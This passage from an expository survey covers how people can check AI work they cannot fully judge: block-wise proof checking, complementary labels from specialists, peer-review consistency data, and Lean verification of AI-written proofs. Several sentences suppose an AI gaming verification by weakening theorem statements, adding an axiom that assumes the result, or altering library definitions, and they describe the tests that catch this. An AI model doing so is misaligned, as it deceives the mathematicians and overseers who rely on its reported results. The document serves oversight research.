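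The researchers compared the block method with asking the same model to check the whole proof at once. They used 16 AI-written proofs for research problems, in which mathematicians had identified 24 errors. The block method found 66% of the errors and the whole-proof check found 54%, with nearly equal precision. Further runs raised the block method's figure only to 71%, so the repeated checks mostly missed the same errors. On 100 research papers with mistakes that their authors had later corrected, the block method did better, but both methods missed about 40% of the known errors even after eight runs.

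The improvement depended on rewriting the steps so that they could stand alone; splitting the proof was not enough by itself. When the model judged each original step of a competition proof with no view of the rest, it did worse than in any other version of the experiment. When it judged one step at a time with the full solution in view, it needed six runs, or about 56 checks, to find as many errors as a single check of the whole proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) similarly notes that statements such as "a = b" seem incomplete in isolation but have a precise meaning where they occur in a proof.

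The method also needed a final step that reviews the objections to the blocks, discards false alarms and looks for errors that the block checks missed. When the researchers removed this step and accepted every objection, the results were worse than those of the ordinary check. Rewriting the proof is also risky because the model may silently repair a mistake or introduce one. Comparing each block with the original proof helped a little. *ProofGap* (2026), a test of step-by-step reasoning, also turns written proofs into small conditions to check and links each one to the step it came from.

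Barkallah and colleagues tested the approach only on mathematics, with AI checkers, but they expect it to carry over to empirical science. For the heart-failure paper, it would expose a shifting definition of heart failure, because each block would have to include its own definition. It would also show that both arguments about dose rely on the same block, the one that fills in the missing records.

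It would not bring up ancestry if the paper never mentions it. The conclusion could be wrong even if every block is correct and every definition is consistent. The person who checks the top block has to decide whether the blocks beneath it are enough to establish the conclusion, and she would need knowledge from more than one field to see that they aren't.

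## Combining verdicts from specialists who each know one field

A cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease may still be able to say that it is not a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents a method for checking AI systems using judgements of this kind, called complementary labels. A complementary label marks one particular answer as wrong and leaves open which answer is right. No specialist has to understand the whole question, and nobody has to split it into parts.

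### One specialist, one yes-or-no question

Suppose an AI system chooses one of K possible diagnoses for each patient, and each diagnosis belongs to a different specialty.

1. For each patient, a computer picks one of the K specialists at random.
2. The specialist reads the case and says whether the diagnosis is the one in her field.
3. If she says yes, the researchers have an ordinary label. If she says no, they have a complementary label.
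4. The researchers compare the label with the AI's answer.

When a specialist confirms an answer, that verdict shows whether the AI was right. When a specialist only rules an answer out, the AI was wrong if it gave that answer, but any other answer it gave could be right or wrong. Over many patients, though, these "no" verdicts, known as complementary labels, are enough to estimate how often the AI is right.

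Let A be the AI's accuracy and q the share of ruled-out answers that it avoided. When the AI is right, it always avoids the ruled-out answer. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers, and because the computer picks specialists at random, the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of them. The AI then avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). So

q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1),

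which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Take 400 patients and four specialists. The table shows how the verdicts might fall.

| | The AI gave this specialist's diagnosis | The AI gave another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist says yes (100 patients) | 70, AI right | 30, AI wrong |
| Specialist says no (300 patients) | 30, AI wrong | 270, unknown |

Based on the yes answers, the AI's accuracy is 70 out of 100, or 70%. For the no answers, q is 270/300, or 0.9, so the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, also 70%. Counting errors gives the same result. A specialist exposes one in three wrong answers, so 30 exposed errors suggest about 90 errors among the 300 patients, or 30%.

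The standard error, which measures the typical effect of chance, is 4.6 percentage points for the estimate from the yes answers and 5.2 for the estimate from the no answers. Yin and colleagues combine the two, giving the first a weight of 56% because it is more precise and the second a weight of 44%. The combined estimate has a standard error of 3.4 points.

The method measures the AI's average accuracy but gives little information about any one patient. About 60 of the 270 unknown answers are wrong, and nobody can tell which. If a randomly chosen specialist rules out a diagnosis the AI didn't give, the chance that the AI is right rises only from 70% to 78%.

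### The price of breadth

With n complementary labels, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is

(A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n.

With K answer options and an accuracy of A, researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many complementary labels to match the precision of ordinary labels. With four options and an accuracy of 70%, that is 3.9 times as many. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71 times as many, because a specialist exposes only one wrong answer in 15 and chance has a large effect on how many she catches.

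If the researchers only wanted to test one AI system once, it would be more efficient to send each case to the specialist who covers the diagnosis the AI gave than to pick a specialist at random. Her answer would always settle whether the AI was right, and 400 such answers would reduce the standard error to 2.3 points. But labels from randomly chosen specialists don't depend on the AI's answer, so researchers can reuse them to test other systems or many versions of the same one. Random selection also keeps the specialist from guessing the AI's answer, which matters because the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues became too confident in answers they had already seen.

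### Tests without any specialists

Yin and colleagues first tried the formula on standard multiple-choice exams. They tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, except in mathematics, where they tested GPT-4.1-nano. The table gives each model's estimated accuracy with the standard error, averaged over three runs. The first two estimates each used 300 labels, or 120 for the graduate science exam. The last used the same number of ordinary labels plus K − 1 times as many complementary ones.

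| Exam (number of options) | Accuracy on the full exam | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels | Both, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University and professional subjects (10) | 78.0% | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| Medical licensing (4) | 92.7% | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| Graduate science (4) | 59.5% | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| Mathematics (5) | 44.2% | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 |
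| Mathematics, reasoning step by step (5) | 83.9% | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 ± 1.6 |

The weighted estimates differed from the full-exam accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 points for estimates from ordinary labels alone. This is a small gain for many extra labels. The method is more useful when ordinary labels are scarce or unavailable.

Two further tests were closer to the intended use. In the first, the AI had to identify which of 16 industries a Japanese company belonged to from its financial report, with each industry standing for a different kind of analyst. The AI was right only about 20% of the time. With 496 reports, the complementary labels put its accuracy at 10.8% with a standard error of 16.5 points, which made the estimate almost useless. With 3,269 reports, they gave 26.6% ± 5.9, compared with 21.7% ± 2.9 from the ordinary labels. In the second test,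 the AI sorted summaries of medical papers by type of disease, and the complementary labels gave 68.8% ± 1.1, compared with 70.4% ± 1.0 from the ordinary labels.

Yin and colleagues generated every yes and no in these tests from the known answers, so no analyst or doctor took part. The results confirm the algebra and show how large the chance errors are. They provide no evidence that a cardiologist can reliably rule out heart disease.

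### Improving an AI with complementary labels

The same labels can guide the design of AI systems. Yin and colleagues used two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, in which an AI writes instructions for other AI models, tests those instructions and keeps revising the ones that score well. They replaced the usual score, accuracy on known answers, with a score from complementary labels. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on graduate science, mathematics and the medical summaries. Comparing them with systems from a search guided by the true answers would have been a stricter test, because it would show how much performance is lost by using the weaker labels.

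The researchers tried both the raw share q and the corrected estimate of A as the score, and reported whichever did better. On the medical summaries, ADAS reached 61.6% with the raw share and 67.8% with the corrected estimate. On graduate science, it did better with the raw share, reaching 47.2% compared with 42.4% for the corrected estimate. The researchers attribute the corrected estimate's worse result there to its greater variance. But the correction stretches the differences between candidates by the same factor as the noise, so it can't change which candidate scores highest on a given set of labels. The gaps must come from how the search programs used the numbers, or from chance, and they are large enough to make small improvements hard to trust.

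Training a model directly on complementary labels, which each name a wrong answer, becomes very hard when there are many options. If four answers are equally likely, ruling one out gives about a fifth of the information in the true answer. With 100 answers, it gives about 1/458. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that older methods reached only 5% to 7% accuracy on a set of pictures in 100 categories. Its method raised this to 46% by sorting the pictures into groups that look alike and offering the labeller, itself an AI model, the same four candidate labels for every picture in a group. Each label then appeared with only a few groups, so it gave a hint about what the picture showed.

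This remedy would be hard to apply to work that people can't judge, because much of the extra information comes from an AI model that can already identify similar pictures. The uneven choice of labels also breaks the assumption in Yin and colleagues' formula that every wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

### Wrong exclusions and overlapping fields

People make mistakes when they rule things out. For *CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers saw a picture with four randomly chosen labels and selected one that did not fit. They wrongly ruled out the correct label 2.8% to 5.2% of the time, depending on the set of pictures. For comparison, random choices would have been wrong only 10% of the time on the sets with ten categories. The workers also favoured certain labels, such as "airplane" and "automobile". Yin and colleagues avoid this bias by having a computer choose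 the option.

Even a few wrong exclusions can ruin the estimate. If a share ε of the complementary labels rule out the right answer, and these mistakes are unrelated to the AI's own, the formula gives on average

A − ε(KA − 1).

Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and the AI's true accuracy is 70%. The estimated accuracy would be about 63% with four options and 46% with ten. Collecting more labels would make the researchers more confident in the wrong estimate without correcting it. Wrong labels can also reduce accuracy when they are used for training. When Wang and colleagues replaced computer-generated complementary labels with human ones on a ten-category dataset, the accuracy of one standard method fell from 64% to 35%. They found that wrong labels were the main cause.

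Nobody seems to have measured how often specialists make such mistakes under this protocol, and figures from medicine vary with the patients studied. *Role of multidetector computed tomography in the diagnosis and management of patients*, the plan for a trial of heart scans, cites studies in which hospitals wrongly sent home between 2% and 12% of patients with chest pain. In *Independent Predictors of Repeat Emergency Room Presentations*, only 0.6% of 1,066 patients had a heart attack within a year of an emergency visit for chest pain that doctors had attributed to another cause. Those patients were fairly young, and none had been given a blood test for heart damage, so their cases may have been easy. Both figures come from hospital emergency care, not from cardiologists answering a single question.

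Specialists can also say yes too often. *Getting a balance between generalisation and specialisation in mental health services*, a psychiatry article, mentions evidence that specialists "pull" cases toward their own specialty. In the example with 400 patients, suppose the specialists wrongly claim 10% of the cases outside their fields. They would then say yes 130 times instead of 100. The estimate of the AI's accuracy based on the yes answers would be 56%, while the estimate based on the no answers would still be 70%.

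Comparing the two estimates is therefore a useful check on the specialists, but it can miss mistakes that lower both. For example, if specialists wrongly reject 10% of the cases in their own field and wrongly claim 3% of the others, both estimates are about 64%.

Some patients belong to two fields. An overactive thyroid can cause heart failure, for example, and both a cardiologist and an endocrinologist could reasonably claim the patient. Whether the AI's answer counts as right then depends on which specialist the computer picked. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that handling overlapping fields and uncertain or biased answers would need more elaborate versions of the method.

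### Questions with no list of answers

The method also needs a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work can be put in this form. For instance, when a large online service fails, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs.

A journal could try the same with the paper about the gene variant and heart failure. It could list possible explanations for the doubled risk, such as a direct effect of the gene, higher doses, faulty diagnoses and a coding error, and ask a specialist about each one. But several of these could be partly true at once, and the real explanation might not be on the list. If it is missing, every specialist can correctly say no, and any option the AI chooses is wrong. The formula would still put the AI's accuracy at 1/K, or 25% with four options.

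A worse problem is that the explanation may depend on more than one field. In the heart-failure paper, the explanation combines the geneticist's knowledge of ancestry with the cardiologist's knowledge of doses, so neither can confirm or rule it out alone. Partitioned supervision suits questions whose possible answers are spread over many fields, provided that each answer can be judged by a specialist in one field. It doesn't give specialists the knowledge they need to see a fault that involves two fields.

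### Majority votes need independent mistakes

Asking several cardiologists and going with the majority is a simple protection against one cardiologist's mistake. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time with five cardiologists and 92% with eleven.

As with repeated checks on the parts of a paper, extra votes can't correct a mistake that every voter makes. If a fifth of the cases mislead every cardiologist, the majority can be right in at most 80% of cases.

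A vote across different fields can also overrule the only specialist who understands a problem. If only the statistician understands why an analysis is invalid, the geneticist and the cardiologist can outvote her. It would be better to let any specialist raise an objection and have other people in that specialist's field vote on it.

Votes don't have to count equally. For independent reviewers answering a yes-or-no question, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is

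log(p/(1 − p)).

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first outweighs five reviewers like the second. Using these weights requires knowing how reliable each reviewer is. Reviewers' own confidence is a weak substitute, as the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues showed.

### Estimating reliability without the right answers

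Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate reviewers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their method can start by taking the majority verdict on each question as the provisional answer. It estimates each reviewer's error rates by comparing her verdicts with these answers, then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to reviewers who seem more reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

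Three reviewers are enough to see why this is possible. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be their chances of being right on a yes-or-no question, and g₁₂ the rate at which the first two agree. If their mistakes are independent and equally likely whichever answer is right, then 2g₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). The same holds for the other pairs, and combining the three equations gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1)/(2g₂₃ − 1).

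Suppose the first reviewer agrees with each of the other two 66% of the time, and those two agree with each other 58% of the time. Assuming all three do better than chance, the researchers can work out, without knowing any of the right answers, that the first is right 90% of the time and each of the others is right 70% of the time.

The calculation goes badly wrong if two reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose the second and third trained together and agree 90% of the time, though each is right only 70% of the time. The formula then puts the best reviewer's accuracy at 68% and the other two at 95%. A panel that used these estimates as weights would give the least weight to its most accurate reviewer. The same could happen with AI reviewers, since Goel and colleagues found that accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

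Such estimates also need reviewers who judge many of the same questions, which is rare in science. At the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, 1,474 reviewers gave about 6,000 scores, or roughly four each. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the meeting, therefore used a simpler model in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They treated each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's private opinion of that paper. The estimated variances of these three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Correcting for harshness removes the smallest part, and about half of the remaining variance is private opinion.

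### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence had two separate committees review about 10% of the submissions to NeurIPS. The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale and didn't tell the committees about the second copy of each paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment.

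| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In 2021, a committee that accepted papers at random would have rejected about 77% of the other committee's choices, so the real committees agreed much more often than chance would predict. They were least consistent about the papers they rated highest. When one committee chose a paper for a talk or a special mention, the other left it out 89% of the time.

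The conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions, partly for how interesting they are, so reviewers can agree that a paper is correct but disagree about whether to accept it. The results therefore don't mean that reviewers are wrong about half of what they accept. In a survey about papers with split decisions, committee leaders said in 48% of their answers that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. The organisers eventually rejected four papers that one of the committees had accepted, because they considered each to have a fatal flaw. A better test of oversight would give two panels the same papers with known errors and ask only whether the conclusions hold.

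Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used AI to split the 2021 reviews into separate claims. Only a third of a committee's claims also came up in the other committee, and 81% of the issues came from a single reviewer, which fits the low overlap that Kim and colleagues found between human reviewers. Liu, Guo and colleagues estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a large enough group would eventually raise. Keeping only the issues that a majority noticed would therefore discard most issues, including any serious flaw that only one person spotted. But keeping every issue would let in mistaken criticisms, because the papers clearly contradicted 18% of the claims that could be checked against them. The AI checked the claims against the final versions of the papers, so some of the criticisms may have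 been fair when the reviewers wrote them.

### More reviewers, and more agreement

Averaging more scores makes a panel more consistent, but only slowly. If two reviewers' scores for the same papers have a correlation of r, and their errors are independent, the average scores of two panels of n reviewers have a correlation of

nr/(1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is 0.3, the correlation for panels of three would be 0.56, close to the 0.55 and 0.59 that the two experiments measured. To reach 0.9, each panel would need 21 reviewers. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses a simple model of a committee that averages scores and then applies a cut-off. Given the measured correlations, the model predicts that one committee would reject 48% of the papers the other accepted in 2014, and 49% in 2021, which is very close to what happened.

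Cortes and Lawrence's estimates imply a higher r of about 0.5, which should have produced a correlation of 0.75 between panels of three. The actual correlation may have been lower because reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, which would make them look more reliable than they were, like the two reviewers who trained together.

Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied a similar conference that received over 40,000 submissions for 2027. From the first scores, they estimate that a rerun with new reviewers would accept 47% of the same papers, down from 56% in 2023. Giving each paper 3.9 reviews instead of 3.1 would take about 50 more working years and raise the share of accepted papers that belong among the best from 58.5% to 60.8%. Nobody knows the papers' true quality, so "best" here means those that a very large number of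 reviewers would rank highest.

Discussion makes reviewers agree more, but it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the score changes that followed discussion at the 2024 conference, without adding new information about the papers. The correlation between reviewers rose from 0.17 to 0.27, while the share of selected papers that belonged among the best fell from 62.8% to 59.6%. Real discussions can correct misunderstandings, which the simulation leaves out. But at NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed after discussion, from 0.575 to 0.586.

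The same caution applies to AI reviewers. *APRES* (2026) reports that AI committees can disagree much less than the NeurIPS committees did, especially when their models come from the same family. This could mean that they share the same mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by their number of references would agree, but their decisions would not be correct. They argue that if errors are unavoidable, it may be better for committees to make different ones, so that no type of paper is always rejected.

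A shared checklist carries the same risk, because it directs every reviewer to the same points. Liu and colleagues built one from criticisms in past reviews and had AI check each paper against it. In simulations with AI reviewers, the checklist reduced the error of three-person committees by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on ICLR papers. In a study with 20 people, it reduced the error in their ranking of papers from 0.48 to 0.22. But the simulations measured error against the average opinion of many reviewers, and the human study measured it against the conference's own ranking, so a mistake that most of the field makes would count as correct in both.

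## Mathematics: what experts still check when a computer checks the proof

In a debate, or when people split a problem into parts, a person still has to judge the last step and can get it wrong. With a formal proof, a computer checks that step. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from earlier steps, definitions or a few axioms, which are assumptions that mathematicians accept without proof. The kernel applies the same rules to a school exercise as to a proof that no specialist can follow. An overseer who relies on the kernel doesn't need to trust the generator or match its ability.

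Someone still needs to read the theorem's statement, even when Lean checks the proof. Lean keeps the statement separate from the proof, and its kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement, not whether the statement says what people meant.

### How a valid proof can prove the wrong theorem

The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, such as 11 and 29. In Lean, this can take the form that for every number n there is a larger p with the right property:

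`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime`

Suppose an AI writes this instead:

`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → (p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime)`

An "and" sign has become an arrow, which stands for "if … then". The line now means that for every n there is some p such that, if p is larger than n, then p and p + 2 are both prime. Taking p = 0 proves this, because zero is never larger than n and logicians count an "if … then" statement as true whenever the "if" part is false. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the result has nothing to do with twin primes.

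The Xena Project, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, gives an example of the opposite mistake in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. The blog's faulty version allows any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, because no proof of a false statement will compile. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are the dangerous ones, and training that rewards an AI for proofs that compile may encourage them.

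An expert in Lean can spot either mistake in seconds, but some statements are much longer. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its statement means, including definitions of most of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit none of the infinite families in the list. In November, Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and considered the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

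That evidence rules out only some mistakes. If a definition left out one of the sporadic groups, the list would be incomplete, the statement would be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But if a definition let in thousands of extra groups, the theorem would be weaker than the real one, the system could still have proved it, and only a person who read the definitions would notice.

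### What people read in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ, which takes a complex number s and returns another. The points where ζ is zero are closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. At a minute a line, one person would need about 136 working years to read it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library, and human experts review it.

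The certification was so quick partly because the statement was already in Mathlib and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Under the statement, every s where ζ is zero must have real part ½, unless s is a negative even number or 1. *The Twenty Lines*, a page on the website Artificial Wasteland, tests what these two exceptions do by removing them. The last row of the table instead adds a condition, to show how easily the statement could have been too weak.

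| Change to the statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove the exception for negative even numbers | False, because ζ(−2) = 0, so nobody could prove it |
| Remove the exception for s = 1 | Equivalent to the original |
| Add the condition that the real part of s is greater than 1 | True but easy, because ζ has no zeros there |

The exception for s = 1 shows how a detail of the software can matter. In ordinary mathematics ζ has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll built this part of the library and describe it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that Loeffler first announced had no exception for s = 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the value at 1 had been 0, that statement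 would have been false whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true.

Alpöge's release also proves the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. Its statements about these functions were new, so they had received less scrutiny than Mathlib's. All the statements and the list of axioms come to 24 lines, about one for every 700,000 lines of the original proof. A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definitions of the functions in the statements.

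### Ruling out tricks and faulty checkers

Even if a theorem is stated correctly, the files underneath could change what it means or how Lean checks it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the results of his own tests in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An AI could cheat by adding an axiom that assumes the result, so he confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It could also alter Mathlib's definition of ζ without changing the text of the theorem, so he compared all 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical. The communities also wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

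Running such tests takes large machines. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had 13 million lines of Lean, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company gave him access to a 96-core machine. By the day after Alpöge released his proof, dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported file.

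The kernel could still have a bug that lets it accept a false proof. Lean's creator notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that AI agents are good at finding such bugs. Twice in August 2026, he published reports on bugs in Lean's own kernel. One protection is to check the same proof with several kernels, written separately and in different programming languages. A kernel called nanoda accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, needed just over three.

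Con-leche also comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote this kernel and its proof under close supervision by the computer scientist Joachim Breitner, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. This is somewhat circular, because Claude also helped to produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a bug in the official kernel could in principle hide a flaw in con-leche. But nanoda has a different developer, and a false proof would have had to exploit flaws in all of these programs at once, which is much less likely than a mistake by one human referee.

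On 25 November, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Sutherland built and checked it too. Its file of statements matches the original's character for character, but it uses a different version of Mathlib. Sutherland compared the definitions and found that the top-level ones are the same but some lower ones differ. Nobody had formally checked that the two sets of statements are equivalent. Both versions passed their own checks, so these differences cast no doubt on either proof, but they show that identical text can depend on different definitions.

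### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released far more mathematics at once, with far less checking. The company describes the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model produced the results. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release them, then put them in a public repository with rules for revising and citing them. According to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026), the manuscripts report progress on 372 problems.

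OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, 14 others had needed repairs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls such repairs normal for mathematics at the frontier. OSVerify, the filter that looks for fatal errors, later found mistakes in other preprints, but their main conclusions held.

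About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew had none. This is weak evidence that the code makes a manuscript safer, because one error caused all three withdrawals, and a single error placed at random would more often than not have fallen among the 55% of manuscripts without code.

The better reason to trust the code is that a computer can check it, but someone still has to compare each formal statement with the theorem in the manuscript. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the statements matched the theorems. A month later, Xena reported that people had still not systematically run the necessary tests on many of the papers, though it saw no reason to expect failures.

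For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. Paper 194, for example, gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Xena considers impressive in itself. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could still believe that a computer had checked the proof of the whole conjecture.

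For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had to read a few lines carefully, and they had already discussed most of the difficulties in them. The OpenAI release contains hundreds of statements from many fields that need the same care. Each statement needs a reader who knows both its field and Lean, or two people who each know one and can work together. Formal proof mostly solves the problem of experts lacking time to check steps, but there is still a shortage of people with the knowledge to cover so many fields.

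OpenAI tried a different approach on 26 October, when it announced three more results, in harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum field theory. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the results. These experts advised a different release strategy for each result.

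### How long experts take to grade a proof

When there is no formal proof, experts have to read the argument. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, measures how well AI systems do on research problems that people have solved but not yet published. For its third round, in October 2026, it chose ten problems with human proofs of at most 12 pages. Five AI systems each had 24 hours and no human help.

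About thirty experts then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them (*Third Batch Benchmark*, First Proof, 2026). They gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. Wrong answers could receive negative scores, to encourage a system to give no answer when it had no sound proof.

| | ProofCouncil, which combines several models | GPT-6 Astra alone |
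|---|---|---|
| Correct, third round | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct, second round (OpenAI's model of the time in the last column) | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Cost, third round | $1,888 | $36 |
| Cost, second round | $3,200 | $117 |
| Adequate citations, third round | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The experts met for two days, according to First Proof's press release (2026). If all thirty worked both days, they spent 60 working days on at most 50 solutions, or more than a day on each. GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost an average of $3.60 to produce. At the experts' pace, one person would need about four working years to grade OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, and longer if the manuscripts are harder to read than answers to problems with short proofs.

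Human verdicts can also be less clear-cut than a kernel's. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best model in the second round answered "six or seven" of the ten questions correctly, so at least one answer was apparently hard to classify. A proof might skip a step that one expert finds obvious and another considers the main difficulty, whereas Lean would not accept the proof until someone filled in the step.

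Exposition was generally weak. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. A formal check of correctness would not have detected this weakness.

### Cohn's argument about who does the remaining work

Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, thinks this weakness matters a great deal. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), an essay on Terence Tao's blog, he argues that the aim of academic mathematics is understanding, and that an answer is only part of it. People have to question deep ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, so even a well-written discovery takes a lot of collective work before others can use it.

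Among mathematicians, this usually works as an exchange. Someone who solves an open problem benefits from the guidance of those who posed it, and in return helps them understand the solution and suggests new problems. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, for solving a problem Cohn had worked on for years. He considers her solution a clear gain for himself too, because it led to new research he could contribute to.

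He argues that current AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. They often write cryptic proofs full of needless calculation. Such a proof may be correct and contain important new ideas, but going through it can be slow and unpleasant, and the people who do so get little credit. A company that publishes hundreds of these proofs gets the credit for the solutions and leaves much of the work to others. This is similar to technical debt in software, the extra work left for later when a programmer writes something quickly and untidily.

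Part of this burden is avoidable. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Mitchell Taylor describes how he uses AI to verify his own research in Lean and explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can do so. If that is now practical for one person, an AI company can surely verify its proofs in Lean before publishing them and state clearly which theorem the code proves. Referees would then only have to check that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem, which is much less work than searching for a sign error.

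But formal verification doesn't answer Cohn's main complaint, since he already accepts that the proofs may be correct. It can even add to the debt. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large formalization effort but worry about calls to do it as fast as possible. They think a poor effort would probably do lasting damage. For example, if other AI systems build on Axiom's 5,600 lines of definitions before anyone has read them, one mistake could change the meaning of many later theorems.

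Mathematicians have also learned from the AI proofs. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Roman Sauer recognised a trick from his own work in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". This fits Cohn's account, though, because Sauer already understood the trick, and someone without his background might have seen only a long calculation.

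OpenAI's shepherds are a partial answer. They make somebody responsible for explaining the results, but still leave much of the explaining to outside experts. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) had a more basic objection to the October release: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Whether the exchange is fair therefore depends partly on whether experts in a field wanted the answers enough to do the work that comes with them.

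### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

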